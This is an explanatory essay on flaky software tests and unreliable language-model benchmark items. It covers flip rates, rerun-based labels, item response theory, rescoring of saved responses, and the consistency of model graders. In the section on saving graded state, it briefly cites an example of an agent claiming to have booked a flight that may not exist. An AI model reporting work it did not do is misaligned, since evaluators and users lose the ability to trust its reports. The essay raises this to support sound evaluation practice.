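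An and colleagues replayed six months of HANA records through this system. At least 96% of the failures it called flaky were flaky according to the records. With the best settings, it caught 76% of the flaky failures and saved 62% of the machine time that reruns would have taken. Calling every failure flaky would have been right about 75% of the time, because that share of the failures in this data was flaky. The trial covered only the 22% of failures that had a usable error message. Many of the others happened during setup or ended in a timeout.

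Matching symptoms also shows that many flaky tests can share a cause. In the HANA data, a single connection error accounted for 1,522 failures across 120 tests. Parry and colleagues found that flaky tests often fail in clusters that share a root cause. In a ranking by flip rate, one unreliable server can therefore push dozens of tests to the top, and repairing those tests one by one would waste time.

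To train a detector or measure how well it works, researchers need tests already known to be flaky or not flaky, and they usually get these labels by rerunning tests. BMW reran many of its tests 50 times every weekend, when the code hardly changed, and reran certain failing tests up to three times during the week. Gruber and colleagues took their labels from those runs. At Google, according to Micco, the system reran tests ten times when they started to fail, and Leong and colleagues checked their flip counts against flakiness records that came partly from reruns. Both companies can find flaky tests from history without new reruns, but they needed many earlier reruns to confirm that this works.

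Labels that come from reruns are also incomplete, because a test can be flaky even if every rerun gives the same result. In *FlakeFlagger*, Alshammari, Morris and colleagues (2021) ran the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each and found 811 flaky tests. They estimate that 10 runs would have revealed only 26% of these, 100 runs 45%, and 1,000 runs 67%. Of 70 tests that earlier researchers had found flaky in the same versions of these projects, only 28 showed any flakiness even in 10,000 runs.

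Reruns look far more effective in the data of Ge and Zhang, who reran failed jobs from open-source projects up to ten times. (A job is one part of an automated build.) They found that 99% of the flaky jobs passed within five reruns. They had the advantage of starting from a failure. If a test fails at random once in 100 runs, a single rerun after a failure has a 99% chance of passing and exposing it. After a pass, ten more runs have only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Run history is valuable because everyday work supplies the hundreds of runs needed to catch that first failure. Reruns can still miss flaky jobs, as Ge and Zhang found when they inspected 50 jobs that had failed all ten reruns and identified four more that were flaky.

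Wrong labels can make a detector look worse than it is. An and colleagues examined 82 failures that their system had classified as flaky but that were labeled otherwise. They were able to rerun 24 of the most doubtful ones, and all 24 were flaky.

For flip counts, I would expect the opposite error to matter more.

A flaky test that fails very rarely will usually pass all its reruns, so researchers label it as sound. It also has very few flips, so a flip count doesn't flag it. The trial then scores the flip count as correct, even though both methods missed the flaky test.

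### Four conditions behind the method

These results depend on four facts about software testing. Anyone applying flip counts to other records, such as benchmark results, needs to check whether those facts hold there.

*De-Flake Your Tests* (Ziftci and Cavalcanti, 2020) describes a key assumption of regression testing, that a test should always pass or always fail when the code and configuration stay the same. Under this assumption, mixed results on unchanged code are a sign of a fault in the test, its environment or the program. If a correct program could sometimes fail a sound test, that test would flip too, and its flips would not show whether the test was faulty.

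**Genuine changes are rare at each step.** At Google, 96% of code changes don't alter the result of any test. A flaky test that fails at random in 5% of its runs flips between nine and ten times on average over 100 consecutive pairs of results. A sound test whose result genuinely changes at one step in 1,000 averages 0.1 flips over the same period, so the two are easy to tell apart. If the sound test's result changed at one step in ten, it would average about ten flips, and the count couldn't separate it from the flaky test.

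**Genuine changes persist.** When a commit breaks a feature, the feature normally stays broken until someone repairs it, and then normally keeps working. The history therefore has long stretches of the same result, with a flip only at each end. BMW's rule about five failures in a row depends on this pattern. If programmers often broke and repaired the same feature in alternating versions, a reliable test would have the same scattered failures as a flaky one.

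**Engineers can tell which code changes could affect a test.** Google records which files each test depends on and reruns a test only when one of those files changes. DeFlaker is more precise because it checks which changed code the test actually ran. BMW's file counts are much cruder, but adding them still turned a poor detector into a good one. This information is most useful when genuine changes are common, as they were in the BMW trial, where most non-flaky tests had recently failed for a real reason. Without the code-change data, the best flip rate in that trial did barely better than flagging every test.

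## Which items are unreliable and which are only borderline

A correct program always passes a sound test, but a language model can solve a sound problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. So mixed results, even from a single model version, can come from either a faulty item or a borderline one.

### Five items with known causes

Suppose a strong model attempts five items many times, and the attempts are independent.

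One item has a wrong answer key. The model gives the correct answer on every run and the grader always marks it wrong, so *p* is 0 and the item never flips.

A question may have two equally defensible answers but a key that accepts only one. If the model picks between them at random, its pass probability, *p*, is 0.5 and the expected flip rate, 2p(1 − p), is also 0.5. A sound but difficult mathematics problem that the model solves on half its attempts has the same expected flip rate.

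The remaining two items have faults outside the question and the answer key. In one, an erratic grader rejects 10% of correct answers. The model always answers correctly, so *p* is 0.9 and the expected flip rate is 0.18. The other is a coding task with a tight time limit. The model always solves it given enough time, but one attempt in five runs out of time, so *p* is 0.8 and the expected flip rate is 0.32.

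| Item | Pass probability | Expected flip rate | Faulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with two defensible answers | 0.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Sound but hard problem | 0.5 | 0.50 | No |
| Task that sometimes times out | 0.8 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Grader that rejects 10% of correct answers | 0.9 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Wrong answer key | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Ranking items by flip rate puts the hard but sound problem in a tie for first with the ambiguous question. The item with the wrong answer key comes last, tied with the easiest sound items. Changing the cutoff or adding reruns doesn't help. Two items with *p* = 0.5 produce any given string of passes and fails with the same probability, so the scores alone can't separate the ambiguous question from the hard problem. An evaluator would have to look at something else, such as the answers themselves.

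The effect of the erratic grader also depends on the model. For a model that answers correctly half the time, the same grader lowers *p* from 0.5 to 0.45 and the expected flip rate from 0.5 to 0.495, so the fault makes the item look very slightly more stable.

Many real graders make the same mistake every time. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, where the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". This item flips only if the model's formatting varies, and a model that always writes "$7.00" always fails it. Rescoring a saved response would expose the erratic grader in the table, but this grader would give the same score again.

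An evaluator who logs timeouts and similar failures can find them without a flip rate. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, treats truncated or empty responses as missing instead of wrong. About 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts at its highest reasoning setting failed this way. Counting them as wrong pulls that setting's plain average below that of the next setting down, although it ranks higher when they are treated as missing.

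### Faulty items that rarely flip

Real faults can be just as stable as the wrong key in the example. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had six Qwen3 models of different sizes answer every item in six benchmarks 20 times. They looked for items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones, and inspected some of these items. The table shows four that were faulty, with the within-version disagreement calculated from the pass counts.

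| Item | Fault | Passes out of 20, weakest model to strongest | Within-version disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapling reports (GSM8K) | Wrong key | 6, 19, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.44, 0.10, 0.27, 0, 0, 0 |
| Counting divisors (MATH) | Wrong number extracted as the key | 17, 20, 20, 20, 0, 20 | 0.27, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Naming a fallacy (MMLU) | Two options with the same meaning | 20, 0, 20, 19, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.10, 0, 0.10 |
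| Volume of a gas (GPQA) | Correct option listed twice | 19, 4, 3, 4, 0, 2 | 0.10, 0.34, 0.27, 0.34, 0, 0.19 |

In the stapling question, someone staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 AM to 11 PM. The answer is 1,800, but the key says 360, as if the work had stopped at 11 AM. The three strongest models answered 1,800 in every attempt and were marked wrong every time. Only the weaker models flipped between passing and failing. In the divisor question, the largest model gave the correct answer, 6, all 20 times and scored zero, while a smaller one answered 12 all 20 times and got full marks.

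The fallacy question's low flip rate is more surprising because the question is ambiguous. "Irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi" are two names for the same mistake, but the answer key counts only the first as correct. All 120 responses chose one of the two, and each model chose the same one almost every time. An ambiguous item flips half the time only if the model picks each answer about equally often.

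Across the four items, 13 of the 24 model-item pairs had no flips. This share can't be generalised to all faulty items, because Hu and colleagues chose items where results fell as the models got stronger, which favours pass counts near 0 or 20. Still, it shows that wrong keys and duplicate options can go unnoticed through 20 reruns.

### How often one model version gives mixed results

Sound items can also flip often. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. To answer a question, the agent writes an input file for the PHREEQC simulator, runs it, finds the relevant number in the output and picks an option. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so it adds no randomness. Zhang and colleagues ran one GPT-5.1 setup four times on the whole benchmark.

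| Passes out of 4 | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 42 |

Over four runs, GPT-5.1 had mixed results on 118 of the 200 items (59%). On average, two runs disagreed on about 32% of the items. An item with *p* = 0.9 has a 66% chance of giving four matching results, so some of the other 82 items would probably flip in further runs.

Most of the 118 items on which GPT-5.1 was inconsistent are probably borderline. Using the same interface, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 84% of the benchmark correctly in its main run, missing only 32 items, so it passed at least 86 of the 118. A few of these passes could be lucky guesses among four options, but Sonnet's accuracy barely changed in three reruns. GPT-5.1's mixed results also became more common as the simulator's output got longer, up to a point. They affected 47% of items with outputs of at most 10,000 characters, 74%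 of those with 20,000 to 50,000, and all seven with 50,000 to 100,000. This suggests that the model had trouble finding the right number in a long file, which is part of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether the item or the model is at fault. Each agent may take at most 24 steps per question. Gemini 3 Flash Preview hit that limit without answering on 117 of the 200 questions when it had to look up sections of the output one at a time, and on 57 when the output came in one piece. When it did give a readable answer, it was right more than 90% of the time either way. The limit could be seen as a fault in the environment or as a fair test of an agent's efficiency.

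Questions about documents can be far more stable. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) tested twelve model configurations on 470 questions about venture-financing documents, asking each question 20 times per configuration. On the 427 questions that passed an audit, 91.3% of model-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Only 1.9% had a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7. In another 6.3%, the model was never right, which could be because the answer key was wrong or the question was too hard.

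Alam counts an item as unstable if the answer changes at all, even from one wrong answer to another, so somewhat fewer items changed score. The number of unstable items ranged from 6 for Gemma 4 31B to 162 for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Both models answered practically the same questions, so a count that differs 27-fold between them can't measure only the quality of the questions.

Although a model's result on an item can vary between attempts, its pass rate is fairly stable. Hu and colleagues collected 50 responses from Qwen3-8B on each item and compared two separate groups of them. Items with a high pass rate in one group also tended to have a high pass rate in the other, with a rank correlation of at least 0.85 on all six benchmarks. Different items also had clearly different patterns of results. With enough attempts, an evaluator can therefore measure a model's pass probability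 on each item quite well, but can't tell from that probability why the model fails.

### The items that flip most can be the most informative

Psychometricians, who study how to measure people's abilities with tests, have a standard way to describe how a pass probability depends on ability. It is called item response theory. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, give its common two-parameter form, which sets the chance of passing an item to

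p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, and *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which *p* is 0.5. The discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply *p* rises with ability. If *a* is large, a small improvement in the model turns likely failure into likely success.

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much a single result helps to pin down θ. For a pass/fail item it is

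information = (dp/dθ)² / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is large if the pass probability changes quickly with ability, and the denominator is the variance of the result. Differentiating the formula for *p* gives dp/dθ = a p(1 − p). Substituting this into the expression for information gives

information = a² p(1 − p) = (a² / 2) × 2p(1 − p)

The last factor is the expected flip rate. Among items with the same discrimination, those that flip most give the most information about the model's ability. This is the main objection to treating flips as a sign of a bad item. An item that a model passes 99% of the time hardly ever flips, but another pass on it adds very little information. With *a* = 1, its information is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, so about 25 such items give as much information as one item that the model passes half the time.

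Suppose a benchmark has 100 sound items, all with *a* = 1, and a model passes 20 of them with probability 0.5 and the other 80 with probability 0.95. The total information is 20 × 0.25 + 80 × 0.0475 = 8.8, so the standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√8.8, or 0.34. If an evaluator deletes the 20 items that flip most, the benchmark loses more than half its information. The total drops to 3.8, and the standard error rises to 0.51.

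Equal discrimination is a strong assumption, but anyone who reports only an average score, as many leaderboards do, implicitly relies on it. Truong and colleagues prove that if a model's total score captures everything its results reveal about its ability, then all items must have the same discrimination. This is the Rasch model, a simpler form of item response theory. Under it, ranking items by expected flip rate is the same as ranking them by information. This equivalence depends on pass/fail scoring. Patel and colleagues average partial-credit scores over several attempts, and in their model an item's information depends on *a* but not on *p*.

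The formula also distinguishes an ambiguous question from a hard one. If both weak and strong models pick at random between two defensible answers, *p* stays at 0.5 at every ability level, so the curve is flat and *a* is 0. The item then gives no information about ability, despite its high flip rate. If the answer key is wrong, the curve falls as ability rises. Reruns of one model version give only one point on the curve, so an evaluator needs models of different ability to see its slope. Successive versions of a model supply more points, but the evaluator must then estimate how ability changed between them.

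### Ambiguous items do flip more

There is still a reasonable case for flips. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that ambiguity limits how well any model can do, however large it is. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target answer before anyone reads the question, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the question removes. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, H(Y) is 2 bits. Clear questions remove both bits, so the ceiling is 1. If every question leaves two options equally defensible, the questions remove only one bit and the ceiling is 0.5.

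Majumdar divides the shortfall into missing information, which somebody could supply, and subjective choices, which have no fixed answer. A fully specified programming task involves neither, so a sufficiently strong model could pass every sound task on every attempt. As models improve, borderline items should disappear from such a benchmark, and the remaining flips should come increasingly from ambiguity, graders and the environment.

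Two points weaken this argument. The ceiling limits how often a model can match the key, but the model's answers don't have to vary, as the fallacy question showed. A task with many valid answers also need not flip. Majumdar notes that different programs can satisfy the same specification, so a test suite that accepts all of them gives a stable score. The score flips when the grader accepts some valid answers and rejects others.

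Alam's data allow a rough check. The models in that study saw only an excerpt from each document, while the person who wrote the key had read the full document. An audit flagged 36 questions because the excerpt or the source didn't contain the quotation supporting the answer. On these questions, 25.5% of the model-question combinations were unstable over 20 runs, compared with 8.7% on the questions that passed. On the 17 whose evidence was really missing from the excerpt, 33.8% were unstable.

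Instability is therefore a weak sign of a faulty item. Those percentages amount to about 110 unstable combinations on flagged questions and 447 on clean ones. About 20% of unstable combinations are on flagged questions, compared with 8% of all combinations. Without the two smallest models, the 20% rises to about 25%, which fits the idea that flips become more useful as models improve. These figures also overstate how well the method finds faulty items, because in 17 of the 36 flagged questions the excerpt contained the necessary numbers and the model only had to do a calculation.

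The missing evidence may not have caused the instability, either. Alam wrote down how far instability should fall, then recut the excerpts for ten questions to include the evidence. Instability fell from 26.7% to 20.8%, which is well short of the target and could be due to chance. The flagged questions were also harder in general, so they may have been unstable for the same reason as any borderline item.

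Comparing models gives better evidence that instability is partly a property of the item. Alam took the five least stable questions for one leading model and checked how many were among the ten least stable for another. On average 19% were, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Difficulty explains part of this overlap, but among questions of similar difficulty the overlap was still 5.6 times the chance level. If several unrelated models all give inconsistent answers to the same question, the question is worth checking.

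### Would flips have caught the errors that audits found?

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) audited samples from fifteen popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. The samples contained 3,062 questions, not counting one visual benchmark that needed a new answer format. They removed 310 badly written questions and corrected the answer key for another 26.

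That ratio of twelve to one is encouraging for using flip rates, because badly written questions are the most likely to produce varying answers. One GSM8K question describes ten cow stalls and then refers to "the twenty stalls", and a model could resolve that contradiction differently each time. Many of the faulty reading-comprehension questions had more valid answers than anyone could list in a key, so a model's score would flip whenever its wording changed between a listed answer and an unlisted one. A wrong key, however, may not cause flips. One question states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer in the key is 2. A strong model will answer 14 and be marked wrong every time, so its score will never flip.

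Vendrow and colleagues warn that their count of bad questions is a minimum, because they would miss any bad question on which every model agreed with the answer key. A flip count would miss those questions too.

Truong and colleagues used annotations from the same group to compare ways of finding faulty items. In their GSM8K data, 88 of 997 questions were invalid. Their own methods assume that models which do well on the rest of the benchmark also tend to pass any sound item, so they flag items whose results correlate weakly or negatively with results on the others. They compared these methods with two measures of disagreement between models, one of which was the variance in their predictions. This variance resembles a flip rate, but it compares different models instead of repeated runs. The correlation methods found clearly more of the invalid questions for the same amount of checking.

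On nine benchmarks, experts then reviewed the 50 items that looked most suspicious from the correlations, and in the best case 84% of them were faulty. Truong and colleagues also checked 100 GSM8K questions for grading faults, which Vendrow and colleagues hadn't covered. About 30 of the 100 were invalid, nearly all because the grader rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "15.0" for "15". Stable faults like these can badly distort rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second afterward.

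Evaluators who can see a model's probabilities can measure its uncertainty without reruns, but those measurements may not identify unreliable items. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) measured how evenly models spread probability over the options they didn't choose. The scores for individual items had almost no correlation between models, so Song and Park decided against using them to judge single items. They had more success replacing the wrong options with city names and looking for questions that models still got wrong. Among 373 questions that experts had checked, this method flagged two, both faulty, but missed the other seven faulty ones.

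The most useful sign of a wrong answer key is that strong models contradict it. Land and Bikel collected answers from 114 models on about 21,000 items and tested whether models became more likely to contradict the key as their ability rose. Of the 200 items that looked worst by this measure, 95% were mislabelled. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%, while counting disagreement among all the models gave 73.5%. GPT-5.4 decided which items were mislabelled by weighing the judgements of several strong models, so the comparison may favour methods that rely on strong models.

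Before fitting their model, Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items on which every general-purpose model gave the same answer. That shared answer matched the key on most of these items but contradicted it on a smaller group. Land and Bikel treat such a contradiction as a warning sign in itself. A flip count would rate both groups as perfectly stable.

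## Rerunning the grader on a saved response

An evaluator who saves a model's response can grade it again without rerunning the model. The response is then fixed, like the code in a software test, and a sound grader should give it the same score every time. If the score flips, the cause is the grader or the environment it runs in, not a borderline item that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others.

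Rescoring also divides an item's disagreement into two parts. Let *g* be the chance that the grader passes one particular response. A model version's pass probability, *p*, is the average of *g* over all the responses it might give, and the usual formula for variance gives

2p(1 − p) = 2 × average of g(1 − g) + 2 × variance of g

The left side is the expected disagreement between two complete attempts. The g(1 − g) term is the disagreement that remains when we rerun only the grader, and the variance term comes from differences between responses. If a model answers correctly half the time, the erratic grader that rejects 10% of correct answers barely changes the flip rate. But two gradings of the same response disagree 9% of the time, compared with 0% for a perfect grader.

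### What to save and how to rerun it

1. Save everything the grader reads. For a SWE-bench task this is the patch, a file listing the model's changes to the code. A terminal task needs a copy of the machine's final state, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the database contains a reservation.
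2. Load the response into a fresh copy of the environment. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks, originally graded each patch in the workspace the agent had just used. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how leftover compiled files could make the tests run the old code instead of the agent's fix.
3. Run the grader several times with the same software versions, test list and resource limits. It helps to use different machines and days, since ten reruns during one network outage may all agree.
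4. Compare the scores. If the reruns disagree with one another, the grader is flaky. If they agree with one another but not with the original score, something has changed since the first grading.

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the grader on 1,929 saved patches from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. The patches covered 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers graded each patch six times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

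Only two patches, both for the same task, got mixed verdicts in the runs with four processors. Cutting the processing power changed the majority verdict on only those two. When Bjarnason and colleagues reran the models as well, between 27% and 37% of tasks gave mixed results over five attempts. The agents were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most flips on this benchmark evidently come from the models. Ranking its tasks by plain flip rate would therefore mostly find borderline items.

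Rescoring was also cheap. All 11,574 runs took less than 69 hours of computing time, or about 21 seconds each.

Ding and colleagues found more disagreement with the original scores. For 23 patches (1.2%), all six reruns gave a different result from the original. Seven of these cases followed a change to the list of required tests. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, and the researchers had cut off network access for the reruns. The other seven, all on one task, have no known cause and didn't recur on a second machine. Rebuilding the environments changed the majority verdict on 16 patches. So six reruns on one machine can agree on a score that another machine wouldn't give.

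### Reference solutions

Most coding benchmarks come with a reference solution, which the grader should pass every time. This solution is especially useful to rerun because even one failure shows that something is wrong, whether the result flips between runs or the solution fails every time.

Benchmark makers routinely use this check to remove flaky tests before release. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) and *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) repeat it several times and require consistent results. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) builds each environment three times and runs the reference solution three times in separate containers (isolated copies of the environment). *SWE-sweep* (2026) uses ten runs and excludes a task if any hidden test fails even once.

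*REAP* (2026) mentions a less obvious reason to repeat the runs. A brief infrastructure failure can make a test fail before the fix and pass after it. The benchmark then records the test as evidence that the bug is gone, although the test may be unrelated to the bug.

A few runs catch only the worst flaky tests:

| Chance that the test fails a correct solution | Chance of passing 3 checks | Chance of passing 10 checks |
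|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% |

Published counts often include other failures, so it is harder to tell how many flaky tests these checks remove. *SWT-Bench* (2024) excludes 311 of the 2,294 original SWE-bench tasks because the reference patch caused errors or didn't pass reliably. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) drops 87 tasks for unrepeatable results, but some of them depended on unreachable outside services or on tests that can't run alone. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured flakiness more directly by rescoring the same model solutions repeatedly, and found flaky tests in 34 problems of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. It kept those problems, ran the tests 11 times and took the majority verdict.

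Later audits still found many faults. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 247 of them mainly for defects in the grader or environment. They discarded 16 tasks because the list of required tests named a whole file, so any flaky failure in that file would fail a correct patch. If a file has 200 tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch fails about 18% of the time, even though each test looks almost perfectly reliable. On other tasks, the test program started up to 128 parallel processes for a small file and crashed before running any tests.

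Ding and colleagues also found flakiness in SWE-Bench Pro. In a batch of 63 tasks, one reference solution failed one of its three baseline runs because of an intermittent crash. The same crash made two previously accepted patches fail.

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of 89 tasks. Twelve had broken because outside software or websites had changed since release. Model auditors who read the tasks often disagreed about which tasks these were, but running the reference solutions revealed all twelve. When the researchers tried their method on 34 tasks from other benchmarks, reading also failed to reveal a grader whose results varied randomly. They suggest repeated execution as one remedy.

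A reference solution may fail because of the evaluator's own setup rather than a fault in the benchmark. In the environment used for *Veritas* (2026), and only there, the Terminal-Bench 4.0 reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that 23 of 50 sampled SWE-bench tasks failed their reference check on every run. Some failed because the researchers' replacement grader couldn't run the tests of two projects. The scores were wrong either way, but deleting the tasks from the benchmark would have been a mistake.

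### When the grader is another model

Model graders change their verdicts much more often than the software tests in the SWE-bench replay did. Ayyagari saved answers from ten models and had each grader compare each one with a fixed baseline answer ten times, at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two verdicts on the same comparison differed 5.2% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The service may have returned stored verdicts for some repeated requests, so the true rates could be higher.

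These results broadly fit other reports, such as *Jagged Judges* (2026), which gives a range of 2–9% for leading models under similar repetition. According to earlier work summarised in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), graders repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Newer models still grade long pieces of work inconsistently. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write follow-up scientific papers, had 52 submissions graded four times. GPT-6-Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade all four times, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), repeated grades for the same project differed by 2 percentage points on average for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and by 5 for GLM-5.3 Flash.

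A changed verdict from a model grader is harder to interpret than a changed test result because a reasonable grader may choose either of two almost equally good responses, which is a version of the borderline problem. Yagubyan deliberately used close pairs, and on average 11 verdicts were needed for the majority to match the result of 50 verdicts with 95% probability. The flips show that a single verdict on such a pair is unreliable, but not whether the cause is an erratic grader, vague criteria or the closeness of the responses. An evaluator could check whether the flips occur on many models' responses to the item, which would suggest vague criteria, or only on a few close comparisons.

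It also helps to rerun the grader on responses of known quality. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) uses a model to test repaired web applications in a browser. Over three runs of 200 tasks, this grader passed 99.8% of the reference fixes and 0.2% of the versions that still had the bug. Model graders can evidently be very consistent when the question is concrete and has one clearly right answer.

### Items that fail together

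If several saved responses that normally pass all fail in the same run, the likeliest cause is something they share. Parry and colleagues, who call this pattern systemic flakiness, looked for it in the 10,000 runs of each Java project that Alshammari and colleagues had collected. They measured how far apart two tests' failures were with the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (runs in which both fail) / (runs in which at least one fails)

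A distance of 0 means the two tests always fail together, and 1 means they never do. The researchers then grouped tests with small distances between them. Of 810 flaky tests, 606 fell into 45 groups with an average of 13.5 tests each. In one project, two login tests failed in exactly the same eight runs out of 10,000, each time because a connection was refused. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 0.0064 runs.

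Network problems contributed to 25 of the 45 groups, and faulty outside services or libraries to 14. Only 10 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had any such groups. Such groups also occur in industry. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) examines 127 issue reports at SAP that each covered several tests.

Benchmarks have similar shared weak points. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that many Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks download software from the same outside servers. Running many tasks at once can exceed those servers' request limits, causing unrelated tasks to fail together. Tasks can also share grading code. Two bugs in such code affected 13 of the 34 tasks from other benchmarks that Buchanan and colleagues checked.

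Suppose an evaluator rescores saved responses every night, and 20 items each fail at random on 5% of nights. On average, one of them fails per night. If the failures were independent, ten or more would fail on the same night about once in 90 million nights, so failures like that almost certainly have a common cause.

When many items flip together in an ordinary benchmark run, the cause could be the model, because a new version may be worse at a whole type of question. Rescoring saved responses rules out the model, so the cause must be the environment or shared grading code. The evaluator should then fix the cause and repeat the run before ranking any items. Otherwise, one faulty run can add as many as two flips to the history of every affected item.

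### Faults that rescoring misses

If a grader is wrong about a saved response on every run, its verdict never flips. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) separates a model grader's error into a systematic part, the average error over runs, and a fluctuation around that average. Reruns reveal only the fluctuation. In that study, a grader that required an exact match with the answer key rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, and it would reject the same 48 on every rerun.

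Averaging repeated grades doesn't remove systematic error either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that averaging makes essay scores more stable but no more accurate. In the data science study, repeated grades from one model differed by only 2 to 5 points, but the harshest and most lenient graders were 28 points apart on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash's grades were consistent largely because it kept giving the maximum score.

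Most faults that auditors find in coding benchmarks are also of this stable kind. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. The main faults are tests that demand unstated details, tests that check too little, and incomplete or misleading instructions. Rerunning the tests on a saved patch would normally give the same wrong verdict.

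A grader can pass the reference solution every time and still reject other correct solutions. Ding and colleagues tested an offline grader that had only the software libraries the reference solution needed. On 11 tasks chosen to expose this problem, the reference solution always passed. Of 15 other patches that the normal grader accepted, six failed every time because they needed different library versions. Evaluators can catch such faults by rescoring accepted patches from several models whenever they change the grader.

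In agent tasks, the environment also affects the response. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Anthropic observed that some AI models begin by installing many Python packages and, under strict limits, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Rescoring can't recover the answer those models would have produced with more memory.

In Anthropic's measurements, tripling the recommended resource limits cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% of attempts but barely changed the success rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4, so much of that gain must have come from approaches that used more resources. On SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources, five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

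Time limits can have a larger effect. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two harnesses, and the scores differed by about 20 points under the standard limits. Most of that gap disappeared when the agents had up to 32 times as long. Detecting this kind of environmental effect requires rerunning the agent under different limits, so the results again include the model's own variation.

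## Flips between two versions of a model

Routine benchmarking usually leaves one result per model version, so every flip in the history is between two different models. Software teams can interpret flips in a changing program because real changes in a test's result are rare from one version to the next, those changes persist, and engineers can often tell which tests a commit could affect. All three conditions can fail when the model version changes.

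### Noise and change in one flip

Suppose an older version passes an item with probability p₁ and a newer one with probability p₂, and each makes one independent attempt. The result flips if the older version passes and the newer one fails, which has probability p₁(1 − p₂), or the other way round, which has probability (1 − p₁)p₂. Adding these and rearranging gives

chance of a flip = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + (p₂ − p₁)²

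The first two terms are noise, the variation in each version's own results, and the last is the square of the real change. Wang uses the same sum of two variances to describe the noise when two models answer one question. If the versions are equally good, the change is zero and the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p).

| p, older version | p, newer version | Noise | Squared change | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
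| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If either version passes an item half the time, the chance of a flip is 0.5 whatever the other version's pass rate is. A real improvement can even make a flip less likely. An item whose pass rate stays at 0.7 flips 42% of the time, but one whose pass rate rises from 0.7 to 0.8 flips only 38% of the time.

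One attempt per version can't separate noise from change, and adding more items doesn't help. Imagine two benchmarks with 100 items each. On the first, both versions pass every item with probability 0.5, so nothing has changed and every flip is noise. The second has no noise, but half its items have changed completely. Of these, 25 go from always failing to always passing and 25 go the other way. Of the rest, 25 always pass and 25 always fail. On both benchmarks, an evaluator should expect about 25 items to pass twice, 25 to fail twice and 25 to flip in each direction.

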